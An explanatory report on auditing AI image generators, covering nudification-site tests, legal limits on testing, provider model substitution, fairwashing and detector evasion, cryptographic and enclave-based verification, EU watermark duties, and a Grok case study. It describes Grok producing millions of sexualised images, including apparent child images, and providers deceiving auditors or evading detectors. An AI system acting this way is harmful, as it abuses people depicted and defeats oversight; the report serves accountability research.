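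Indicator also tested 10 sites. To avoid using a real person's photograph without consent, it uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture of someone who doesn't exist. No site rejected the picture because of its content. Eight began to undress the person in it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free.

The test shows that at least six of the sites could produce realistic nude images from an uploaded picture. It doesn't quite show that they would do this with a picture of a real person who hadn't consented, which is what the law prohibits. The sites mostly asked users to confirm that they had consent by ticking a box or clicking through a warning. A site could claim to have further checks that a fictional person wouldn't trigger. Such checks would be surprising, but an outsider can't rule them out using a fictional face. A volunteer's photograph would be a closer test, except that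 the volunteer has consented, so a site that accepted the photograph would have done nothing wrong in that case. The volunteer could agree to the test while withholding consent from the site, but the auditor would then need a lawyer's opinion on whether this counts as consent under the regulation.

Mantzarlis concludes that regulators need either full access to how the sites process uploaded pictures or a safe harbour for tests with real images that people have donated. Full access would be the stronger option because regulators could find out whether the sites check for consent at all, but it may be difficult to get if the operators are hard to find. At least two sites sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so closing a site would not remove the model behind it.

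Authorities can also press the companies that lead users to these tools. The EU's Digital Services Act regulates online platforms and search engines. Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* says the Act can deal with an AI tool built into such a service but not with many standalone nudification apps. On 2 December the European Commission used the Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep the apps from spreading.

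A ban can also be too broad. In *Addition to the AI Act*, a brief from the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) supported the ban while it was still a proposal but asked for careful drafting to protect legitimate uses. Testing is one such use, but on a literal reading of the ban, an auditor who tries to make a prohibited image is using the system for the purpose of generating it.

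### What an outside auditor may lawfully establish

| | Who may generate CSAM as a test | What other outsiders can test | Who can go further |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Testers the government authorises, once regulations are in force | Refusals, lawful ingredients, sexual images of consenting adults | Authorised testers, if they can get access to the model |
| US | Nobody has clear federal protection | Refusals and lawful ingredients | NCMEC can handle illegal images, but companies control access to their models |
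| EU | Depends on national law | Refusals, lawful ingredients, and, under the ban itself, sexual images of consenting adults | Auditors the AI Office appoints, for the systems it supervises |

Only the UK's approach would let an auditor prove directly that a model can produce CSAM, or measure how often it does. The EU's approach is better for finding out whether a company took proper care, because the authorities can demand records and punish a refusal. A US auditor without the company's help has only indirect evidence. Combining the UK's permission to test with the EU's powers of access would let auditors establish much more than either does alone.

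### Terms of service and account bans

A company could close an auditor's account even if a government had permitted the testing. The terms of use are a contract between the company and the user, and the company can enforce its rules against forbidden requests whatever the user's motive. Its software often can't distinguish a tester from an offender. The EU's ban may lead companies to shut out auditors more often, because the safeguards the EU suggests to suppliers include abuse detection and restrictions on use.

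An early ban can leave the auditor with too little data. Forty refused requests, for example, are too few to show that failures are rare. The auditor could open new accounts, but that may break the company's terms again and give it grounds to dispute the findings.

An outside auditor also risks being mistaken for an offender, as well as losing the account. The Tech Coalition template lets a company label an illegal image as the product of its own testing. If an independent auditor's request produced the same image, the company could report it to NCMEC without that label.

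A company could promise not to ban or sue auditors who follow agreed rules, and could mark their accounts so that its staff know the activity is a test. But it can't exempt auditors from criminal law, and it could apply stricter filters to the marked accounts. A public body could prevent this filtering by registering testers itself and keeping their accounts secret from the company until the test is over.

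## Whether the deployed system is the one that was audited

The audited system can differ from the public one if the auditor's account has stricter filters. A company can also pass an audit honestly and change the product a week later. In both cases the auditor's finding may be correct about the system tested, but the public is using a different one.

### Why a finding expires

The provider of a hosted generator can change the weights, the filters, the instructions for rewriting prompts or the number of denoising steps at any time, and customers see only the pictures. Many changes are improvements, but some just save money. In *FARE*, Kai Yao and Marc Juarez cut a generator from 20 denoising steps to 10, which reduced the time per picture by 46.5% and the energy by about 42%, but made the pictures match their prompts less well.

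*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), which is about language models, uses the term "model substitution" for when a provider covertly runs a different model from the one it advertises and bills for. *API-TAIL* (2026) considers a provider that sends only a small random fraction of requests to a cheaper model. This saves money, and it is the hardest kind of substitution to detect because most answers are unaffected.

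A provider can run the right model in several legitimate ways, so an auditor who compares the service with a single reference copy may accuse an honest provider of substitution. *API-TAIL* therefore has the auditor test whether at least one permitted configuration could have produced the answers. For an image generator, the contract between company and auditor could list the permitted settings and kinds of image compression. A longer list reduces false accusations but makes it easier for a dishonest provider to substitute another model undetected.

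If the provider lets users set the seed, the auditor can repeat some of the original requests. Different hardware can cause small differences, so a slight mismatch proves little, but a completely different picture shows that something has changed. On the many services that don't let users set the seed, the auditor has to work from new pictures.

### Recognising a generator from its pictures

*FARE*, which its authors presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2026, tests whether a picture came from the audited generator. It relies on faint patterns that generators leave in the pixels. The procedure has five steps:

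1. Enrolment: the company and the auditor agree on a contract that names the weights and the generation settings. The auditor then collects pictures from that generator. The main experiments used 100,000 for training and 10,000 for setting the threshold.
2. Training: the auditor cuts the pictures into squares of 32 by 32 pixels and trains a small network to give them low scores. The network's first layer suppresses the visible content and keeps the noise-like patterns. The network also needs examples that deserve high scores, but the auditor has no pictures from other generators. The auditor makes these examples by blurring, compressing, cropping or adding noise to the audited generator's own pictures, and by making tiny changes that are hard for the network to notice.
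3. Threshold: a picture's score is the average of its ten most suspicious squares. The auditor scores the 10,000 pictures kept for this purpose and sets the threshold so that 1% of them exceed it. The false positive rate is therefore about 1%.
4. Checking one picture: the auditor scores a new picture from the service and rejects it if the score is above the threshold.
5. Checking a batch: the auditor averages the scores of five or ten pictures and compares the result with a threshold set on genuine batches of the same size.

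The table shows how often the test caught a change from a single picture, at a false positive rate of 1%.

| What the provider changed | Pictures caught (%) |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion to another model family | 99.5 |
| One Stable Diffusion version to another | 92.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, weights rounded to 4 bits | 98.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, weights rounded to 6 bits | 86.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, 20 steps to 5 | 98.3 |
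| Stable Diffusion 2.1, 20 steps to 10 | 80.9 |

The earlier methods that Yao and Juarez tried caught, on average, at most about 18% of the pictures from swapped models in any group of swaps. *FARE* does much better, but it is weakest on mild changes, which might tempt a provider most. For example, halving the number of generation steps saves almost half the time, and *FARE* misses about one in five of the resulting pictures.

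A false positive rate of 1% is also high for routine monitoring. An auditor who checked 1,000 pictures a day would get about 10 false alarms from an honest company. With a stricter threshold, set for a false positive rate of 0.1%, the test catches 62% of swaps between Stable Diffusion versions from one picture and 98% from a batch of five. The threshold is an estimate, though. If the auditor sets it using 10,000 pictures, the actual false positive rate could be from about 0.05% to 0.17%.

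Testing in batches works less well against a provider that only occasionally substitutes another version. If it does so for one request in ten, 59% of batches of five will contain only genuine pictures. The auditor could instead test many pictures individually and count the flags. With the 1% threshold, they should expect about 10 flags per 100 pictures, compared with 1 from an honest provider.

A dishonest provider could also alter its pictures to get past the test. Yao and Juarez simulated an attacker who knew everything about the detector and altered pictures it had rejected. When the changes had to be nearly invisible, the detector then accepted fewer than 1% of these pictures. Without that limit, it accepted up to 78% in one group of models, so the protection depends on customers objecting to visibly damaged pictures. They didn't test an attacker who trains a copy of the detector to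 practise on, or one who changes how the generator makes pictures.

The method assumes honest enrolment, so a substitute that the company shows the auditor from the start will pass as genuine. The experiments also allowed no changes after enrolment. A company that later began adding a watermark, as EU law now requires, might therefore be flagged, and the test can't distinguish that change from cheating. Yao and Juarez did not try the method on any commercial service. A commercial provider may change its model without giving outsiders a version label they can verify, so the researchers would not have known whether the method's results were correct.

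The test also covers less than most audits. It still worked well when the auditor's prompts at enrolment were on different subjects from the later ones, which suggests it depends little on what a picture shows. It would therefore probably accept pictures from a service that had removed its prompt filter but kept the same model. If an audit found few forbidden images because of that filter, its findings could be out of date without *FARE* detecting any change.

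### Companies that manipulate audits

Secret differences between the audited service and the public one are a problem for any auditor who has to use an interface the company provides. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that an auditor with only one such interface can't detect a company that manipulates its answers just enough to pass. ("Fairwashing" means making an unfair system look fair.)

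Suppose the company passes if a measure of its answers, μ, is at least τ, and the company knows the auditor's queries and how the auditor calculates μ. If its real system passes, the company returns the real answers. If its real system fails, the company finds another system that passes on those queries and returns that system's answers. The auditor sees μ ≥ τ in both cases, so passing answers from the audited interface don't show whether the service customers use would pass.

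Suppose a standard requires at least 40% of generated CEOs to be women, and the public service produces 12%. The company could secretly add "woman" to enough of the auditor's prompts to reach 40%. Generating more pictures would make the auditor's measurement more precise, but it would still be a measurement of the altered system, not the public one. Volkswagen did something similar with software that recognised when its cars were undergoing an emissions test.

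In one experiment, Goyal and colleagues' probe could not detect manipulation from a classifier's answers alone. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* tests several methods of detecting whether a provider has substituted a different language model, including when the provider substitutes models at random, evades known benchmarks or reveals less information. Auditors of image generators should expect the same tactics.

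The proof assumes that the auditor has only one source of pictures, but the auditor could also send the same prompts through ordinary customer accounts, or ask volunteers to do so. If 40% of 200 pictures from the official interface showed women, compared with 12% of 200 from customer accounts, the margin of error on the 28-point difference would be about 8 points, assuming independent images, so chance could not plausibly explain the gap. Pictures that users have already posted online are a weaker source, because people choose what to post and often leave out the prompt.

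This comparison can reveal special treatment, but only if the company can't link the customer accounts to the auditor. It won't reveal a change the company made for everyone after the audit, so the auditor also has to compare new pictures with the original ones.

### Proving which model made a picture

Cryptography could replace some of this guesswork. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe how such proofs work for AI models. In an audit of an image generator, the process could be:

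1. During the audit, the company calculates a commitment, a short fingerprint of the weights that it can't later match to different weights. The auditor records it.
2. The company expresses the model's calculation as equations over whole numbers, because these proofs can't use the usual decimal arithmetic directly.
3. For each picture, the company produces a proof that the weights behind the commitment turned this prompt and starting noise into this picture.
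4. Anyone with the commitment can check the proof, without seeing the weights.

The proof can be short because the checker doesn't repeat the calculation. Much of a neural network's work is adding up long lists of products. In a method called sumcheck, the checker issues a random challenge in each round, and the company's answer halves the length of the remaining sum, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. A company that started with a false total would almost certainly fail, because it would have to give consistent answers to challenges it couldn't predict.

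Producing the proof takes a lot of time and memory. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) tested a general proving system on SDXL, an image generator with 3.5 billion parameters. On a server with 64 processor threads and 4 terabytes of memory, producing the proof took about 19 hours (68,950 seconds). The proof was 146 megabytes and took 17 minutes to check.

Even that was for far less work than making a normal picture. The grid of noise was 4 by 4, enough for a 32-by-32-pixel picture, and the diffusion model ran only once. Proving that run took 44,127 seconds of the total. A picture made in 20 steps with the usual guidance needs 40 runs. If each took as long to prove, the company would need almost three weeks for one picture of that size. A 512-by-512 picture has a grid with 256 times as many cells.

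Systems built for language models are faster. According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), one of them proves a run of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 in 388 seconds, compared with 2,646 seconds for *ZKTorch* on a single token. Xia and colleagues also list a system from the vendor Attestable that proves 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one graphics chip. They warn that results on different hardware and settings aren't directly comparable. None of these newer figures is for an image generator, but similar speeds for diffusion models might make a proof for every picture practical.

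Companies can also use methods that give weaker assurance than a full proof. The 2026 lightweight method records a fingerprint of the model's intermediate values, then reveals a small sample for checking. Recording takes about 6 milliseconds and checking about 12. *ZK-WAGON* (2025) attaches proofs to generated images, but these proofs cover only selected layers of the model, so they can't rule out changes to the others.

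A full proof would be much stronger evidence than *FARE* that the audited weights made a picture, but it would cover only what the company has written into the equations. A proof about the diffusion model alone would not stop the company from changing the prompt beforehand or turning off the image filter afterwards. The company could also attach proofs only to the auditor's pictures, so customers would need software that rejects any picture without a proof.

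### Attestation by secure hardware

A cheaper approach is to run the generator inside a secure enclave. The chip measures the software loaded into the enclave and signs a record of it, called an attestation, with a key that the computer's owner can't extract. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use this to connect an audit to later use:

1. The company loads its encrypted model into an enclave, and the auditor loads the encrypted test.
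2. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed record that links fingerprints of the model and the test to the result.
3. When the company later offers the service from an enclave, the enclave compares the model's fingerprint with the published record and stops if they differ.
4. Each answer comes with a signed record that links the model, the audit result, the user's request and the answer.

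Like the double-blind test of Google's model, the arrangement protects both sides' secrets. It would also catch a mistake, such as deploying the wrong version. An image company could run its prompt rewriter and filters in the enclave too, since the attestation would not cover any that ran elsewhere.

Schnabl and colleagues' prototype for an 8-billion-parameter language model ran on ordinary processors because the enclaves they chose didn't support graphics chips. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics chip. Newer chips have removed most of this extra cost. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found that protected mode reduced the output of well-configured language models by about 1% to 3%, although poor configurations lost 30% to 40%. Both work for Confidential.ai, but *Crypto x AI, AI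 x Crypto* (2026) also reports low overhead, under 7% for an 8-billion-parameter model and almost none for a 70-billion-parameter model. In *EnclaveX* (2026), producing and checking an attestation takes about 1.2 seconds.

None of these tests used an image generator, but the slowdown would probably be small for one too. Asad and Grunseid found that the slowdown comes from encrypted communication and that the calculations are hardly affected. A model the size of SDXL also fits on one chip, so there is no traffic between chips to encrypt.

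The main weakness is that everyone has to trust the chip and its maker, and researchers have repeatedly found attacks on enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues include people with physical access to the machine among the attackers their design resists. But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports that manufacturers have been giving up resistance to physical attacks to gain speed. This matters a lot in an audit because an AI company with its own data centres has physical access to the machines. Attestation is more convincing if the company rents them from a cloud provider that has no reason to help it cheat.

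Attestation is currently the most practical of the strong guarantees because it adds only a few percent to the time needed to generate a picture, rather than days. A regulator could require it for a service whose audit result depends on a particular model and set of filters. Without a requirement, a company that wants to be able to change its product quietly has little reason to offer it.

### What a watermark shows

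Many companies already add a watermark to their pictures. If a detector finds the mark, that is useful evidence that the picture is AI-generated and of which company made it, because the picture probably went through that company's marking software, unless someone forged the mark. The mark doesn't identify the model, because, as *FARE* points out, a company that controls the marking software can put the same mark on pictures from a cheaper generator.

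A cryptographic watermark doesn't necessarily show which weights made a picture. *PP-Mark* (2026) lets anyone verify a watermark without learning the company's secret key. Its proof shows that the mark is consistent with the key and with recorded data from the marking process, but doesn't repeat the diffusion steps. It is therefore better evidence of who marked the picture than of which weights made it.

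A missing mark is weak evidence that a person made the picture. Someone may have removed the mark, or the picture may come from a generator that never adds one. Anyone who runs open weights can skip the marking step if the developer put it in separate software.

### Checking the EU marking duty

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark generated images, for example with watermarks, in a form that software can read, and to make the marks detectable. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for systems put on the market from that date, and on 2 December 2026 for earlier ones. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's note *EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026).

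The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that marks without a means of detecting them don't satisfy the law. The company's solution must also meet four requirements as far as technically feasible. An outside auditor can test all four using generated pictures and a detector.

| Requirement | Meaning in the guidelines | A possible test |
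|---|---|---|
| Effective | The detector finds the company's marks, so people can recognise its AI-generated pictures | Generate pictures through ordinary accounts and submit them to the detector |
| Reliable | The detector is accurate under normal conditions, across different kinds of content | Vary the subject and style, and include real photographs to measure false positives |
| Robust | The detector stays accurate after common changes and deliberate attacks | Compress, crop and resize the pictures, then try to remove the mark |
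| Interoperable | Detection works across companies and marking methods | Check the pictures with another company's detector or a public tool |

The guidelines don't set a minimum detection rate. They refer to the generally acknowledged state of the art and allow companies to consider costs. By the rule of three, an auditor who generated 300 pictures and detected the mark in every one could conclude that the detector probably misses fewer than 1% of similar pictures. If the detector missed 20% of pictures after cropping, the auditor could report that figure, but a regulator or court would have to decide whether that rate broke the law.

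A voluntary code of practice gives auditors more specific measures to check. Faegre Drinker reports that signatories must generally use both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because no single technique meets all four requirements. They must also offer detectors, generally for free, and make watermark detection work across companies by 2 February 2027. Signing doesn't prove compliance, and authorities can still investigate what a company does.

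Fees for using the detector can limit the size of a test. The law firm Freshfields notes that regulators always get free use without volume limits. But under the code, a provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge others for unusually heavy use if its detector is expensive to run, so an independent auditor of a small provider might have to pay to test a large sample.

The company may also run the detector itself, which makes manipulation possible again. It could watermark only the pictures it sends to known auditors, or use its logs to recognise their pictures when the watermark has failed. The Commission prefers public, standard detectors that people can run on their own devices, but lets companies use their own until such standards exist. For now, the auditor can reduce the risk by collecting pictures from ordinary customers and having someone else submit them to the detector.

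A company that passes these tests has shown that it marks its pictures, but not that it still runs the model an auditor approved. It could add the model's version number to the signed metadata. The number would still be the company's own claim, but if someone later proved that another model made the picture, the signature would be evidence that the company gave false information.

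## The Grok case: what outside counts and required audits established

Grok posted the pictures in this case from its own account, so nobody needed a watermark to identify the generator. Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and it answers users publicly on the social network X, formerly Twitter. In late 2025 X built Grok's image editor into the network, so that a user could have Grok alter a photograph from a stranger's post. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Large numbers of users then asked Grok to undress women and children in photographs, or to put them in sexual poses.

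X already had a legal duty to assess its risks and hire an independent auditor every year. Once the pictures appeared, researchers and journalists counted them, governments opened investigations, and two US states eventually sued. The case therefore lets us compare what each kind of check found and who acted on it.

### Counting the images

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. Their newspaper, The New York Times, ran two AI models on 525,000 of these images. One model picked out images containing women, and the other judged whether they were sexual. Staff then checked a selection by eye. The newspaper cautiously estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised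 images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that researches online hate and disinformation, published a larger estimate on the same day, 22 January. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok had posted between 29 December and 8 January. With the help of AI software, it classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, including 101 that probably showed children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. It then scaled these counts up:

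estimated total = (count in the sample / 20,000) × number of images posted

This gives about 3 million sexualised images, of which about 23,000 showed children.

The sampling error is small for the first figure. The usual formula gives 65% plus or minus 0.7 points, or about 30,000 images either way. The error is proportionally much larger for the second figure, which is based on only 101 images and has a 95% range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

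These margins assume that every label is right. Moderate labelling errors would hardly change the estimated share of sexualised images. If the software were 95% accurate on both sexualised and other images, the corrected share would be 67% instead of 65%. Errors could affect the estimate for children much more. If the software wrongly put 0.5% of the other images in that category, it would flag about 100 of them, nearly as many as the total counted in the category. A person would have to check the flagged images to rule this out.

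The estimates also depend on the total number of images, so an error in that total would directly affect them. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* suggests a large error is unlikely, because many services that supply such data get it through X's own API.

CCDH's definition matters more than any of this. It covered photorealistic images of people in sexual positions or situations, images showing sexual fluids, and images of people in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing. Musk's bikini picture would probably qualify. CCDH also didn't look at the prompts, so its total mixes altered photographs of real people with pictures of people who don't exist. The total of three million therefore doesn't measure the number of victims or illegal images. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 CSAM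 images. This overstates the result because 23,000 is the middle of a range, not a minimum, and because a picture of a child in a bikini may meet CCDH's definition without meeting the legal one.

The New York Times and CCDH differ by more than a million images in their estimates, but they counted different things. The newspaper counted only images of women and chose a cautious figure, while CCDH included men and children and covered two more days. Both estimates support the claim that Grok published millions of sexualised images.

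### Why a count differs from a test

An auditor who prompts a generator measures how often it gives in to a certain kind of request. A count of published images combines that rate with two other quantities:

images published = requests × share that Grok fulfilled × share that it posted publicly

Three million images could come from 4 million requests or from 40 million, and Grok's safeguards would look much weaker in the first case. The number of images dropped sharply after X limited image creation to paying users on 8 January, but this doesn't show that Grok refused requests more often, because fewer people could make them.

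A prompt test can't establish how many people were making such images, but CCDH could sample real use because Grok answered in public. CCDH didn't have to generate anything illegal, since users had already made the images, and it could check what X did afterwards. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still accessible on X, Engadget reports, and some images remained available at their direct addresses after X had removed the posts.

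Counts of posts on X could not include images that Grok made in private. According to Futurism, WIRED reported that Grok's website was still producing graphic sexual images of people without their consent, including images of what appeared to be children, after X introduced its paywall.

Counting can also be legally risky. Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over how it collected data from X for a hate speech study. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending when CCDH published its Grok estimate. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* reports that X also blocked AlgorithmWatch's research on sexual AI images on the platform.

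### What EU law required of X

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts extra duties on very large platforms, and the European Commission gave X that status in April 2023. Three of these duties apply to the Grok case:

- Under Article 34, X must assess the risks its service creates, including the spread of illegal content and gender-based violence. It has to do this every year, and also before it launches a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks.
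- Under Article 35, it must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks.
- Under Article 37, it must hire an independent auditor at least once a year to check whether it meets its duties under the Act. If the auditor's opinion is not positive, the auditor has to recommend improvements, as DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) explains.

Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned or assessed Grok as a potential risk. She concluded that the law didn't allow X to leave it out, because Grok is either part of X's own service or a system related to it.

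The most recent of the three reports, X (2025), covers July 2024 to June 2025. X rated the risk of CSAM spreading on the platform as high before safeguards and low after them. It rated the risk of gender-based violence, which includes nude images shared without consent, as high before safeguards and medium after. It acknowledged having "no proactive enforcement" against such images. It also noted that generative AI made illegal images more likely. It described these as content that people might create and then spread on X, and did not consider that X might supply the generator.

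X's method would probably have missed the danger in any case, because it relied partly on user reports, which are a poor guide to a feature that has yet to launch. X used the reports to help estimate how far a type of content reached users, and it treated the small share about child sexual exploitation as a sign of moderate reach.

The report's period ended before X added the image editor, so it could not have described the events of December. But X had let users generate images with Grok since 2024, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026), and it had to assess an important new feature before launch, regardless of when the annual report was due. The Commission had also sent X questions about Grok on 19 September 2025, some of them about antisemitic posts, according to IT-Online. X therefore had reason to think about Grok's risks more than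 three months before the surge.

### What the auditors concluded

FTI Consulting carried out X's first audit and reported in August 2024. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) compared the first audits of all 19 platforms and search engines and found that X was the only one to receive negative conclusions on Articles 34 and 35. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendations, moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. X said it had a separate assessment of its data risks but did not produce it. FTI also reached no conclusion on whether X kept the documents behind its assessments, because it couldn't verify that they existed.

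X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these articles. It argued that the law was unclear, and that the Commission, which was already investigating X, might disagree with FTI. It hired another firm, BDO, for the next audit.

BDO's *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) covers 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025. The overall opinion is "Negative", but mostly because of what BDO left untested. The rules require a negative opinion if any conclusion is negative, and BDO reached no view on 10 provisions that the Commission was investigating. Without those, BDO wrote, its opinion would have been "Positive with comments". The results for all 75 requirements were:

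| Requirements | Result |
|---|---|
| 51 | Positive, or positive with comments |
| 14 | BDO checked only the design of the process, because no relevant case had come up |
| 10 | Not tested, because the Commission was investigating them |

The 10 untested provisions included the duties to assess and reduce risks. BDO tested only one part of Article 34, the duty in paragraph 3 to keep the supporting documents. It therefore didn't examine whether X's risk assessment should have covered Grok.

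BDO said it didn't have the evidence or criteria behind the Commission's proceedings, so it couldn't identify all the risks or design suitable tests. An industry group to which BDO belongs recommends withholding conclusions in such cases. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. The argument for withholding a conclusion seems weak, because FTI had reached conclusions while the same investigation was open, and an auditor doesn't need the Commission's file to notice that a risk report leaves out a major feature. As things stand, audits may stop covering a duty once the Commission starts investigating it.

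Some of the provisions BDO did test had undemanding standards. X was responsible for interpreting the requirements and developing benchmarks. Article 14, for example, requires a platform to be diligent, objective and proportionate when it enforces its terms. BDO reached a positive conclusion on this article, but the audit report defines meeting the requirement as acting "in accordance with X's policies", so X could pass by following its own rules, whatever they were.

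Most conclusions in these audits are favourable. KPMG (2026), itself one of the main audit firms, counted 79% positive conclusions and 6% negative ones in the second round, compared with 72% and 11% in the first. In Albert's reading, auditors in the first round mostly checked whether the companies had documented a process, and any recommendations they made were vague.

The period BDO audited ended six months before the surge, so even a demanding audit could not have tested the new image editor. At most, it could have found that X had no adequate procedure for assessing such a feature before launch.

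### Restrictions and re-tests

On 3 January, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted a post from Grok's account that admitted "lapses in safeguards" and promised urgent fixes. Because the chatbot itself writes posts on that account, this may not have been a considered statement by the company.

X's first restriction, the paywall of 8 January, still let paying users undress people in images. The following week, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. This second restriction applied to all users, including subscribers, according to PC Gamer's *EU investigating Grok and X over whether it made citizens 'collateral damage'*. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis, but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The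 restriction didn't cover Grok's app or website.

In June, *X’s Grok chatbot is still generating fake nude images* (Hutchinson, 2026) relayed new findings from WIRED that users could still make fake nude images of real people in the app. This is good evidence that the safeguards were still failing five months after the company claimed to have dealt with the problem, but not that they were failing as often as before. To measure that, a tester would have had to send the same requests in January and June.

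### The Commission's investigation

Earlier in January, the Commission had ordered X to keep all its internal records on Grok until at least the end of 2026, according to Brussels Signal's *EC opens formal investigation into Musk's Grok after sexualised pics go viral* (2026). On 26 January, the Commission opened a formal investigation. The European Commission's announcement, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), lists two main questions: whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to the platform, and whether it sent the Commission a risk assessment of Grok's features before launching them.

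The second question is easier to answer, because X either sent such a report in time or didn't. Judging whether the safeguards were adequate takes much more evidence. Vergnolle described the investigation as still undecided on 3 December 2026, more than 10 months after it opened.

On the same day, the Commission announced preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, from an investigation begun in April 2024. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) cites Meta's own risk reports as evidence, because Meta had identified the risk and it remained largely unchanged over four annual reports. A risk report can therefore help a regulator even if the company wrote it to reassure people. X's reports left Grok out, so they gave the Commission no such record, although the omission may itself turn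 out to be a breach.

### The lawsuits by Virginia and Oregon

Virginia and Oregon filed separate lawsuits on 23 November 2026 against SpaceX, which now owns both X and xAI, and against companies in its group. Both states rely on consumer protection law. They allege that the companies misled people about the safeguards against sexual images made without consent, including CSAM. Popular AI (2026), in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*, sets out the main differences:

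| | Virginia | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged violations | Misrepresenting the safeguards and their enforcement, and intentionally concealing risks | Misleading assurances, failure to disclose known defects, and offering Grok without adequate safeguards |
| Maximum civil penalty per wilful violation | $2,500 | $25,000 |
| Other remedies sought | A court order, refunds for consumers and the return of gains | A permanent court order and the return of gains |

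The standard in most of these claims is what the companies promised. A court can test such claims more easily than claims based on a general duty to be safe, because it can compare each assurance with how Grok behaved at the time. Oregon's claim that offering the tool was itself unlawful doesn't depend on any promise. Oregon wants the court to count each misleading statement, omission or unfair tactic as a violation. If the court agrees, the number of images won't directly determine the penalty.

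Virginia's complaint also accuses the companies of having "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" to win users for Grok, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). No court has ruled on any of these allegations.

The company replied that sexual content involving minors and explicit images of real people made without consent have no place on X or in Grok, in a statement quoted at length in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026). The company blamed users who deliberately broke its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", and claimed that it acted promptly to tighten the safeguards and keeps testing them.

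The outside counts only partly test this defence. It is hard to believe that people had to work around strong safeguards millions of times in 11 days. But CCDH's total includes pictures the company may never have meant to block, such as imaginary adults in swimwear. Musk wrote on 14 January that Grok was supposed to allow some nudity of imaginary adults, though not of real people. CCDH didn't examine the prompts, so its figures can't separate these groups or show how many users had simply asked. The requests users posted publicly on X would be better evidence.

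Tests run now can't fill the gap, because the system has changed since January. Grok's recent behaviour is also unclear. Virginia's investigators got inconsistent results shortly before the state sued, according to Popular AI.

### Which evidence moved whom

The two large counts came too late to explain the first reactions. By 22 January X had restricted Grok twice, and authorities in Britain, India, Malaysia and the US had started investigations. Anyone on X could see the images, and women whose photographs Grok had altered were complaining in public. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reported an earlier, smaller count, in which the researcher Genevieve Oh found about 6,700 sexually suggestive images from Grok in 24 hours. Hutchinson attributes the company's changes to the threat of bans on X and the xAI app in several regions, which suggests that the prospect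 of losing users mattered more than a precise figure.

The large counts were more useful in the arguments that followed, because they made the images hard to dismiss as a few isolated cases. The New York Times article is among the documents for a US House of Representatives hearing on 4 February. The Commission opened its investigation four days after the counts came out, but it had already ordered X to keep its records, so the counts can't have prompted its initial interest.

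Journalists also found evidence that counting images could not provide. Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. If the report is right, it is strong evidence that the company took too little care.

FTI's audit, 16 months before the surge, came closest to an official warning, and its most visible effect was that X changed auditors. Regulators learned nothing new from BDO's audit about how X assessed its risks. Neither auditor could force X to act. The Commission can, but it had not yet ruled on that part of the case.

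Discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side can demand the other's documents, could establish what outsiders can't. It might show which tests xAI ran before launch, what the results were, and whether anyone chose weaker safeguards to attract users. Vergnolle also mentions accusations that the developer trained Grok on CSAM, which would be very hard to prove from the images alone. But the two state lawsuits were less than two weeks old in early December, so discovery could not yet have contributed much. The Commission can seek the same kind of evidence in the records it ordered X to keep, but X's obligation to keep them may end with the year unless the Commission extends the order.

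## How other high-risk software is checked

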